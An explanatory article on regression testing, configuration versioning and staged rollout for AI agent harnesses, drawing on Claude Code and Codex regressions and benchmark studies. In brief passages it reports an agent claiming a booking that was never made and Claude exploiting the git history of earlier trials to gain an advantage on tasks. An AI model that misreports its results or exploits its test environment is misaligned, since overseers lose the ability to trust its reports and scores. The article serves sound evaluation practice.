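# Regression testing and staged rollout of changes to AI agent harnesses

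## What a harness change is and what a reliability record claims

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a payment service or a code interpreter and using the results to choose the next step. The model itself only turns input text into output text. Other software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, assembles the input, executes the tool calls, keeps the results and ends the task. The harness includes everything around the model that makes it an agent: the system prompt, tool definitions, context management, control loop, retries and default settings.

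Harnesses change often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source coding agents. Any release can make an agent less reliable while the model stays the same, as happened with the coding agent Claude Code in 2026. Regression testing means rerunning checks after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Staged rollout means moving users to the changed agent in steps, so that a failure the checks missed reaches few people.

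### The parts of a harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

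A harness change is an edit to any part of this cycle. The table gives an invented example for each part, in an agent that answers an online shop's customers.

| Part | What it does | Example of a change | How it could cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A new line: "Keep replies under 80 words" | Replies omit the address for returns |
| Tool definitions | Tell the model which tools exist and how to call them | "Refunds an order the customer has returned" becomes "Refunds an order" | The model calls the tool before the goods are back |
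| Context management | Selects which earlier text stays in the prompt | A rule drops tool results more than ten steps old | The returns policy, fetched at the start, is missing when the model needs it |
| Control loop and retries | Executes calls, repeats failed ones, stops the run | The retry limit for payments rises from one to three | A payment that went through but timed out goes through again |
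| Defaults | Supply a value where nobody has set one | Order search returns 10 results instead of 50 | The agent tells customers that older orders do not exist |

None of these edits would look like a bug in code review, and some are sensible.

Settings of this kind can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an example from a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in that result, since its model had scored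 poorly and the post recommends its own programming interface. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that a later model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. A team that made the same edits in reverse, perhaps to save money on storage, could expect a loss of similar size without any change to the model.

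Researchers disagree about what belongs to the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight components, including the permission rules and the sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures, which build the context, execute the action and determine when to stop. It also counts the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, as part of the harness, while *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) assigns them to the model. This disagreement does not matter for regression testing as long as every measurement is tied to a configuration, which is one exact combination of model version and harness version. The configuration now in use is the incumbent, and the changed one proposed to replace it is the candidate.

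### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test gives a function a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. One run is enough because another would produce the same output. This kind of test still works for parts of a harness, such as the code that parses a tool call or adds up a refund, but not for the agent as a whole.

In agent testing, a run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from first input to final state. A trace is the stored record of a run's model calls, tool calls, results, timings and errors. A grader is the test, rule, person or model that decides whether the run succeeded. A grader that is a language model is called an LLM judge.

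An agent's results vary between runs even when nothing about the agent has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public software projects, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst passes of the same configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance from the model's output, did not help. One configuration at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 25.2% in its best. This happens because the hardware that serves the model produces slightly different arithmetic results depending on how it groups and splits the work.

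Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Average scores don't show this variation. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. More than a third of the tasks could therefore pass on one attempt and fail on another. If such a task passed before a harness change and failed once after it, the failure is weak evidence against the change.

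A regression is therefore something more than a different output. It is a real fall in the agent's success rate, or a rise in a particular failure, that a change has caused. Bhardwaj writes the condition as

p_new < p_base − δ

where p_base and p_new are the success probabilities of the incumbent and the candidate, and δ is the drop that the team is willing to tolerate. He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail, for cases where the runs are too few to tell (how many are enough depends mostly on δ).

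Another difficulty is that a task may have several acceptable outcomes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the user than the test allowed for, but failed the test as written. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, advise checking the tool call strictly when a task has one good solution, and checking the outcome when the agent may take an unexpected but correct route. An outcome check has to examine the actual result, because an agent can say it has booked the flight when the reservations database holds no booking. A grader that reads only the agent's message will pass that failed run.

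Errors can also accumulate during a run, because each new prompt contains the earlier tool calls and their results, mistakes included. Heule and Katz, of the code editor Cursor, report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that failed tool calls stay in the context, waste tokens and degrade the model's later decisions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and go on to use different solution strategies. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and no error is repaired, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the figure falls to 67%. Real agents repair some of their errors, and their steps are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration. Still, a test of a single tool is unlikely to detect a one-point loss per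 step. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that every harness change they documented as degrading quality had passed all of the project's automated checks.

### A record of 950 successes in 1,000 runs

A reliability record is the set of past results that a team uses to claim a success or failure rate for a configuration. The claim has four parts: a configuration, a population of tasks, a grader and a count of runs. Suppose the shop's agent has succeeded on 950 of 1,000 requests, and the team calls it 95% reliable. The full claim is that this configuration succeeded in 950 of 1,000 runs on requests like last month's, as judged by this grader.

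Now suppose someone rewords the description of the refund tool. All 1,000 runs used the old wording, so they are evidence about the candidate configuration only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, which nobody has shown yet. The edit could affect more than refunds, because the tool definitions go into the prompt of every model call, including calls about delivery dates.

The population of requests can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose 800 of the requests were questions about orders and 200 were refunds, and the agent got 784 of the order questions right (98%) and 166 of the refunds (83%). If refunds make up half of all requests after the holidays and the agent's success rate on each kind stays the same, its overall rate falls from 95% to 90.5%.

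Changing the grader can also change the figure. If the old grader read the agent's closing message and a new one checks the payment database, it may find 30 runs in which the agent reported a refund that never went through, which lowers the count to 920. Corrections can also raise a score. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Since the grader and the configuration both changed, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed to the rise. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a higher score can come from an easier test rather than a better system.

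The number of runs matters because 19 successes in 20 runs and 950 in 1,000 are both 95%. The smaller sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%, while the larger one narrows the range to between 93.5% and 96% if the runs are independent. Often they aren't fully independent. A thousand runs made up of 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks provide less evidence about new requests than runs on a thousand different requests, and runs that share a fault in the test environment, such as too little memory, fail together. The team also has to state which runs it counted. If it leaves out 40 failed runs because they "only timed out", 950 of 1,000 becomes 950 of 960, or 99%.

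### Versioning the whole configuration

None of this works unless the team knows which configuration produced each run. The parts of a configuration can easily end up in different places: the prompt in an editing tool, the tool schemas (the machine-readable definitions of each tool's arguments) in the code, the model identifier in a deployment setting, and the defaults in a third-party library. If each of these four can be old or new, there are sixteen possible configurations, and a team that compared the incumbent with the candidate has measured two of them. A trace that records only the prompt version could have come from any of eight configurations.

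Rolling back to the incumbent fails for the same reason. Suppose a release adds a required reason code to the refund tool and a prompt line on how to choose it. When failures appear, an engineer reverts the prompt, which takes seconds, but leaves the schema in place because reverting it needs a new deployment. The model must now fill in a code with no instructions for choosing one, in a third configuration that nobody has tested.

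Models and harnesses also depend on each other in less visible ways. Heule and Katz note that OpenAI's models were trained to edit files with patches, while Anthropic's were trained to edit them by replacing strings. They add that a model given the unfamiliar tool uses more tokens and makes more mistakes. An engineer who reverts only the model identifier can leave the old model with the new model's tools.

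Some changes happen without any action by the team. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that most command-line coding agents update themselves or press users to update. A model identifier may be an alias that the provider later points at a newer model. Bolin mentions that external tool servers can change their tool lists in the middle of a conversation, and that an early Codex bug listed the same tools in varying order, which prevented the provider from reusing stored computations and raised costs. The version therefore has to record the values in force, including those nobody chose. For instance, Claude Code stops a shell command after 120 seconds unless someone sets another limit, and a file that lists only the team's own settings would omit that limit.

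Gertler and colleagues propose keeping a record for each release and, for each run, records of the configuration at the start, any material change during the run, and the state at the end. A team can generate one configuration file from the running system, compute a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does), and write the hash into every trace. The team can then compare hashes to check whether two runs used the same configuration. It can restore that configuration only if it has kept the files and the provider still offers the model.

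### The usual order of checks

A candidate normally goes through checks that need few resources and do no harm before those that need more and could affect users. A failure on a test task wastes some computing time, whereas one in live use may cost a customer money. The full sequence has five stages, each designed to answer a different question.

1. Task suite: on golden tasks, which are fixed tasks with an agreed success check that the team reruns after each change, does the candidate still do what the incumbent could do?
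2. Replay or shadow traffic: when the team reruns recorded runs with some steps executed anew, or sends the candidate copies of live requests and keeps its outputs from users, does it cope with the requests that people really make?
3. Canary release: with a small share of live work and a prepared return to the incumbent, does the candidate cause serious trouble once its actions have effects?
4. A/B test: with users or sessions assigned at random to the two configurations, how much better or worse are the candidate's results?
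5. Full release with monitoring: does the success rate hold up as the requests, the tools and the outside services change?

Few teams need every stage for every edit. Heule and Katz describe a shorter sequence at Cursor that consists of an in-house task suite, A/B tests on real usage, and alerts on production errors. In the A/B tests, Cursor judges the agent partly by how much of its code remains in the user's files after a fixed time, and partly by whether a language model rates the user's next message as satisfied. A task suite can instead run the code against tests. The two stages differ in both task population and grader, so a candidate that scores 97% on the suite and 93% in live use has not necessarily become worse between them.

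## Documented regressions caused by harness changes

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, is the fullest public account of harness changes that a company's own checks missed. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made between 4 March and 16 April, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. Anthropic said the API, which other customers use to call the same models, was not affected.

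### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude models can write out reasoning before they act, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. In February Anthropic set the default effort in Claude Code to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

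Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, its internal evaluations had shown that medium effort scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good exchange and explained the change in a dialog inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see by adding startup notices and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the higher default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

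The evaluations could measure the loss, but not how much users would mind it. An average can also hide a larger loss on some tasks. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in a suite are hard, and medium effort lowers the success rate on those by ten points but doesn't affect the rest. The average drops by only two points, although people who use the agent mainly for hard tasks lose ten. Anthropic gives no figures by difficulty, so we can't tell whether this happened.

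### Reasoning that disappeared after an idle hour

Each model call resends the whole conversation, so the provider stores its computations on that text and reuses them at the next call, a technique called prompt caching. The provider deletes them after a period of inactivity, and the next call must then process the whole conversation from the start. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and the first new message consumes a significant part of the usage limit.

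To shorten conversations that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic intended the harness to remove the model's old reasoning once and then go back to keeping all of it. The version shipped on 26 March removed it again on every later turn of the session, because each request set the interface to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness counted it as a new turn and dropped the current reasoning as well.

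The model still had access to its earlier edits and tool calls, but no longer to the reasons for them. For example, if it had worked out before the user's lunch break that a failing test was correct and the payment code was wrong, after the break it would have only a half-finished edit to the payment code with no explanation, and it might well change the test instead. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The change was meant to save users money but seems to have cost them more. Because the text kept changing, the stored computations no longer matched it, and Anthropic believes this is why some users also reached their usage limits early.

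The change had passed review by people and by an automated reviewer, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Several things kept the bug out of sight:

- It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An automated test that finishes in a few minutes never reaches that state.
- Many staff were using a build meant for trying out new features, while customers had the public build.
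- An unrelated experiment with message queuing was active on Anthropic's internal servers and made the bug harder to reproduce.
- An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build.

Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later ran its automated reviewer on the original edits. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but did not find it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the bug, and the test did not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless edits.

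### Word limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. Only the limit on final responses had an exception, for tasks that required more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in its chosen evaluations during several weeks of internal testing, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

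Complaints about the earlier changes led to its discovery. While investigating them, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic does not explain the drop, but the model may use the text between tool calls to plan, and 25 words may be too few for a difficult step.

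Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of runs, or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely here because the same drop appeared with two models.

The line also shipped on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched to the new model that day got both changes at once and could not have known which one caused a problem. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 received the line too, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7's tendencies.

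### How three changes came to look like a general decline

Each change affected different users at different times. Putting the dates together gives five periods:

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force | Sessions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Medium effort | Those on the default setting |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort and the reasoning bug | Those on the default setting, and any that had been idle for an hour |
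| 7 to 10 April | The reasoning bug | Those that had been idle for an hour |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits | All sessions with the three affected models |

In early April, a user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed no problems, while another user on the same version could have had a quite different experience. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

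InfoQ describes more specific evidence from outside the company, an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from reading code first towards editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit lower effort and lost reasoning, but they don't establish the cause because the sessions were not part of a controlled comparison. They do show that traces can contain a measurable change in behaviour while a company's test scores remain steady.

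Anthropic's evaluations showed a loss from the effort setting change before it went out, so InfoQ isn't quite right that they failed to catch any of the three problems.

### The remedies Anthropic announced

Anthropic promised several changes to its process:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad suite of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic will continue testing the effect of individual lines.
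- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- The automated reviewer will have access to more repositories.
- Any change that could reduce the quality of the model's work will have a waiting period, a broader evaluation and a gradual rollout.

The measures for prompts directly address the problem with the word limits. Having staff use the public build would do less to catch the reasoning bug, because the display change had hidden the bug in that build too. A waiting period before release would help more, provided that people use the release candidate as they normally would, including leaving sessions idle over a lunch break. None of these measures would settle a case like the effort setting, where someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter wait.

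Anthropic set no target for outsiders to judge whether the measures work. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after the withdrawal. The user's workaround improved the agent's output. InfoQ treats this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic withdrew, and the workaround addressed five supposed failure modes at once.

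### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about Codex half a year earlier. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team found no single large problem behind them. The complaints had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although neither OpenAI's main product figures nor its staff's own use showed anything wrong.

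The team moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used. It removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove another 80. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the machine that served it. The team also trained statistical models to identify which properties of a request, such as the Codex version, operating system or hardware, correlated with users leaving.

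Two of the causes it found were in the harness. One was that more sessions were reaching compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. The harness sometimes summarised its own summaries. The other cause involved the file-editing tool. When an edit failed, the model occasionally deleted the file and rewrote it from scratch, which is harmless unless something interrupts it between the two steps.

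Other causes lay outside the harness. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Constrained sampling restricts which tokens the model may choose so that its output fits a required format, and a bug in it made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more external tools than before, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups. An agent can therefore get worse even when the user keeps the same model and harness versions.

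The team ruled out many suspected causes. It tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of quality, and version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens for the same results. It also tested two months of prompt changes and found no problem with them. An interface change had added two newline characters around the tool descriptions, but the team concluded that they made no difference. These negative results apply only to the situations that the evaluations covered.

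### The hardening change that the investigation missed

That investigation did not find a fault that was in Codex at the time. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI committed a change that turned on process hardening in the released program. Process hardening makes it harder for an attacker to interfere with a running program. One of its steps deletes environment variables, such as LD_LIBRARY_PATH, that tell the operating system where to look for shared libraries.

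Codex passes its environment on to the commands it starts, so those commands lost the variables too. On some machines, mainly those set up for scientific computing or GPUs, programs could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slower ones without any error message. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, the developer who diagnosed the fault, measured a calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. He puts the slowdown for some GPU work at 100 to 300 times, but gives no timings. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.80.0 confirm slowdowns of more than ten times and credit his report.

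The hardening that caused the missing variables reportedly shipped on 1 October 2025, and the fault lasted about 100 days. The date comes from johnzfitch, who names version 0.43.0 as the first one affected, although OpenAI's release notes list the change under version 0.44.0. He opened his report on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI removed the hardening within about a day. The records mostly support the popular account that nobody identified the change as a fault until that month. However, the description of OpenAI's fix also cites a user report with a lower number, so at least one person had complained about the missing variables before johnzfitch explained them.

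According to the same description, OpenAI had added the hardening as a sensible precaution, not in response to any known attack. A comment in the deleted code explains that the hardening skipped debug builds, which developers use while working on a program. It also took effect before most of the program's logging had started. An earlier crash from the same code had been a warning. OpenAI's fix for that crash records that the engineer could reproduce it in a release build but not in a development build.

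The team tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including releases from before and after the hardening, and found no loss, most likely because the test machines kept their libraries in the standard places. The hardening can't account for all the complaints about Codex, since they began about two weeks before it. Nobody has published a count of the tasks that failed because of the hardening, but johnzfitch lists timeouts among the symptoms, and an agent that waits eleven times as long for a calculation will sometimes run out of time.

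### Thirty-five releases with the same model

All of these cases came to light because users complained. Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, from version 0.0.10 to version 0.10.3, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Every release used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which the researchers hosted themselves so that no provider could alter it. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

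The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39%, and later releases were not significantly better than earlier ones. Token use rose by roughly 70%, from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Releases averaged between 6.9 and 14.3 tool calls per task. The opening prompt had grown by about 8% and the number of model calls by 18%, and these increases multiply because every call sends the prompt again.

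Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. It included rewritten search tools and a new format for tool output. The project had more than 300 automated tests at the time, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks or set a token limit.

How far can we trust the differences in success rate? The researchers point out that the two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, and conclude that the ups and downs between releases are real. That goes too far. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A disagreement rate of 12.3% therefore means that p(1 − p) averages about 0.06, and the standard deviation of a release's score over 100 runs is

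√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. For the difference between two releases it is about 3.5 points. The rise from 27% to 34% between versions 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, which the researchers call the largest single improvement, is two standard deviations, and among 34 such steps one or two of that size would occur by chance. The best and worst releases are at least three standard deviations from the average, which is harder to put down to luck. The growth in token use is on firmer ground, because it is a trend across the whole series and appears in both sets of runs.

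Ben Sghaier and colleagues also assigned each changed file to one of ten components and checked whether changes to each component correlated with success, token use or tool calls. The high-risk components they name are context management and the layer that formats requests to the model and parses its replies. Changes to security code and the plug-in system looked safe.

This is plausible, since the first two components determine what the model reads and how the harness understands its answers.

 

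The statistics behind the ranking are weak, though. Nine measures of change, ten components and three outcomes allow up to 270 correlations, of which about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The study lists five correlations for the whole history and six for the steps between releases. The researchers describe a correction for this problem, but the p-values in their tables match uncorrected ones. Their evidence that large changes to the request layer are dangerous also rests on the ratio of added to deleted lines, which doesn't measure size.

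Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The token increase in version 0.1.5 is 52% in one part and 139% in another, and the success rate of version 0.5.0 is 27% in one part and 32.5% in another. With 100 runs per release, every success rate should be a whole-number percentage unless the researchers left some runs out. The ranking of components is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but it doesn't justify skipping checks on an edit that touches only security code, as the hardening change in Codex did.

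### Three kinds of regression

The cases fall into three groups, which call for different checks.

In a misjudged trade-off, the team knows the change will make something worse but underestimates how much that matters. Anthropic's lower default effort setting is the clearest example. Anthropic needed to know how users would react, and it could have learned that by giving the new default to a few of them first. More runs of the same evaluation would only have measured the small loss more precisely.

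State-dependent faults do serious damage, but only under particular conditions, such as when a session has been idle for an hour, a machine has libraries in an unusual place, or the harness has summarised a conversation several times. A test suite that never creates the condition will not detect the fault, however many tasks it contains. The bug that made Codex switch languages was also state-dependent, although it was in the software that serves the model rather than in the harness.

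Small average losses, such as the 3% drop from the word limits, are spread over many tasks, so every individual trace may look fine. A team can find the loss only by comparing many runs of the current harness and the candidate on tasks the change affects.

We can't estimate from these cases how often harness changes cause regressions. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated because large numbers of users complained, and a company with a few hundred customers might never have noticed the same faults. Companies rarely write postmortems for harmless changes or for regressions they never traced to a cause. All the agents involved are coding agents, whose users can often see quickly that something is broken.

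Outsiders can check some of the companies' explanations more easily than others. Anyone can read the Codex fix, because the code is public. Anthropic's reasons for removing old reasoning are harder to check, and InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that the company mainly wanted to reduce its own costs. The study of Qwen Code avoids the selection problem by testing successive releases, but it covers only one harness, one model and 50 bug-fixing tasks. Still, the cases show that each kind of regression has reached users of a widely used agent after its developers had tested the change.

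## Golden-task suites: building them and using them as a release gate

The first check on a candidate is usually a suite of golden tasks. In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Early in an agent's development, a change tends to have a large effect, which a few dozen tasks can show. Teams often delay building a suite because they think they need hundreds. A mature agent changes in smaller steps, so its suite needs more and harder tasks.

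### Choosing the tasks

The checks that staff already do by hand before a release, the bug tracker and the support queue are good sources of golden tasks. Anthropic's course material recommends turning every production incident into a task, written by the team that owned the incident. But a suite made only from incidents would miss the ordinary requests that the next edit might break.

A suite also needs both tasks where the agent should show a behaviour and tasks where it should not. Mullen and Gunderman give the example of a test that asks about the weather and passes if the agent searches the web. An agent prompted to search for everything would also pass. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it therefore added questions the model should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple.

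The same prompt edit can improve one kind of task and make another worse, as Commey (2026) found in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. The study tried five prompt variants on two small open models, with 30 cases each for extracting data, answering from documents and following instructions. In the largest decline, general rules added to the user's prompt reduced one model's passes on document questions from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. A team that tested only data extraction would have missed this. The models were small and the 30 cases were variations on a shorter handwritten list, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other agents.

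### Fixing the starting state

Every run of a task has to start from the same clean state. Leftover files can cause failures or help the agent. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an advantage by reading the git history of earlier trials.

The sample script in Anthropic's course starts each coding task from the version of the code that existed before the original work. It deletes the success checks from the agent's copy of the code and grades with a separate copy of the checks made before the run. It then adds the instruction file and settings from the branch under test, so the agent works on old code with the new harness. The course warns against a command-line option that makes Claude Code start faster by skipping those files, because the suite would then give the same results however the files were changed.

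The starting state also includes the machine that runs the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at six levels of computing resources while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. At the strictest level, the system killed any run that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. The error rate was 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limit.

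With up to three times the recommended resources, changes in the success rate were small enough to be due to chance, since most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose faster than errors fell, because agents could now install large libraries or run memory-hungry tests. The total gain was 6 percentage points. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase added only 1.54 points.

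A team could mistake such a difference for a regression, for example if the incumbent's results date from last month and the candidate runs on busier machines. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. For a release gate, the safest remedy is to rerun the incumbent alongside the candidate, on the same machines and at the same hours, and to use the stored results only to check for drift. The resource limits should resemble those in live use, because a candidate that starts more processes at once might really run out of memory there.

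### A refund task from start to finish

Suppose a customer of the online shop returned one of two items and the agent refunded both. The team turns the incident into a task:

- Starting state: a fresh copy of a test database. Order 1182 contains a kettle for £40, which the warehouse has received back, and a toaster for £25, which it has not.
- Request: "I've sent back order 1182. Can I have my money?"
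- Success check: the payments table shows a refund of £40 for the kettle and none for the toaster, no other order has changed, and the reply explains that the toaster hasn't arrived.

Database queries can check everything except the reply. A person or an LLM judge has to grade that, because many wordings could be acceptable, and an LLM judge makes errors. The result doesn't depend on which tools the agent calls or in what order.

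Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently give the same verdict on a run. Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. In another benchmark, some tasks told the agent to reach a certain score but passed it only for exceeding that score, so models lost marks for following the instructions. In the refund task, the agent needs access to the rule that the shop refunds only what it has received.

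An engineer then carries out the correct solution by hand and confirms that it passes. Some wrong solutions are also worth trying, such as refunding £65 or doing nothing. If the check looked only for the absence of a toaster refund, an agent that crashed at the first step would pass. Later results can reveal other faults in the task. When a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic suspects that the task is faulty before it doubts the model.

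Next, the team runs each task several times with the incumbent, since single runs vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, and stores the results with the hash of the configuration. Suppose the candidate adds one line to the system prompt: "Act on the customer's request without unnecessary questions." With ten trials per task, the results might be:

| Task | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
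| Trace a late parcel | 9 | 10 |
| Change the address before dispatch | 6 | 10 |
| Cancel an order before dispatch | 7 | 10 |
| Exchange a shirt for another size | 5 | 9 |
| Send a lost invoice again | 8 | 10 |
| Refund a fully returned order | 9 | 10 |
| Refund a half-returned order | 10 | 3 |
| Refuse an address change when the identity check fails | 10 | 4 |
| Average success rate | 80% | 82.5% |

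A gate that used only the average would approve this release, even though the candidate mishandles most half-returned orders and usually changes the address for someone who failed the identity check. Both tasks require the agent to hold back, and the new line discourages that. If the line had no effect, only about one comparison in 650 would show the incumbent getting all ten of its runs right and the candidate getting only three. The one-point gains elsewhere in the table could easily be due to chance.

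*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar pattern in a real coding agent, mini-swe-agent. Its developers had rewritten the prompt so that the model issued commands as tool calls instead of specially formatted text. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but results got worse in 12 of the study's 60 task groups.

Some of those 12 groups probably look worse only by chance. Most groups were small, and one extra failure was enough for a group to count as worse. The researchers had also formed the groups from the incumbent agent's results, so that the tasks in each had mostly passed or mostly failed. A group in which every task passed can't improve, and rerunning the incumbent unchanged would make some of these groups look worse.

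### Capability and regression evaluations

Anthropic distinguishes two uses of a suite. A capability evaluation measures what the agent can do and should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. A regression evaluation measures whether the agent still does what it used to do, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. As the agent improves, tasks can "graduate" from the capability suite to the regression suite. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, runs a separate suite for each.

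In the table above, the exchange task (5 of 10) belongs in a capability suite, and the half-returned order (10 of 10) belongs in a regression suite. Repeated failures on the half-returned order are a reason to block the release. Reviewers can weigh a change on the exchange task against the other results.

For work that has to succeed every time, the average success rate is too generous. Anthropic recommends pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. If a trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent,

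pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of trials has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding in all of five trials. With a 75% success rate, it has a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k trials. It suits tools that propose several solutions for a person to choose from, but not an agent that issues refunds.

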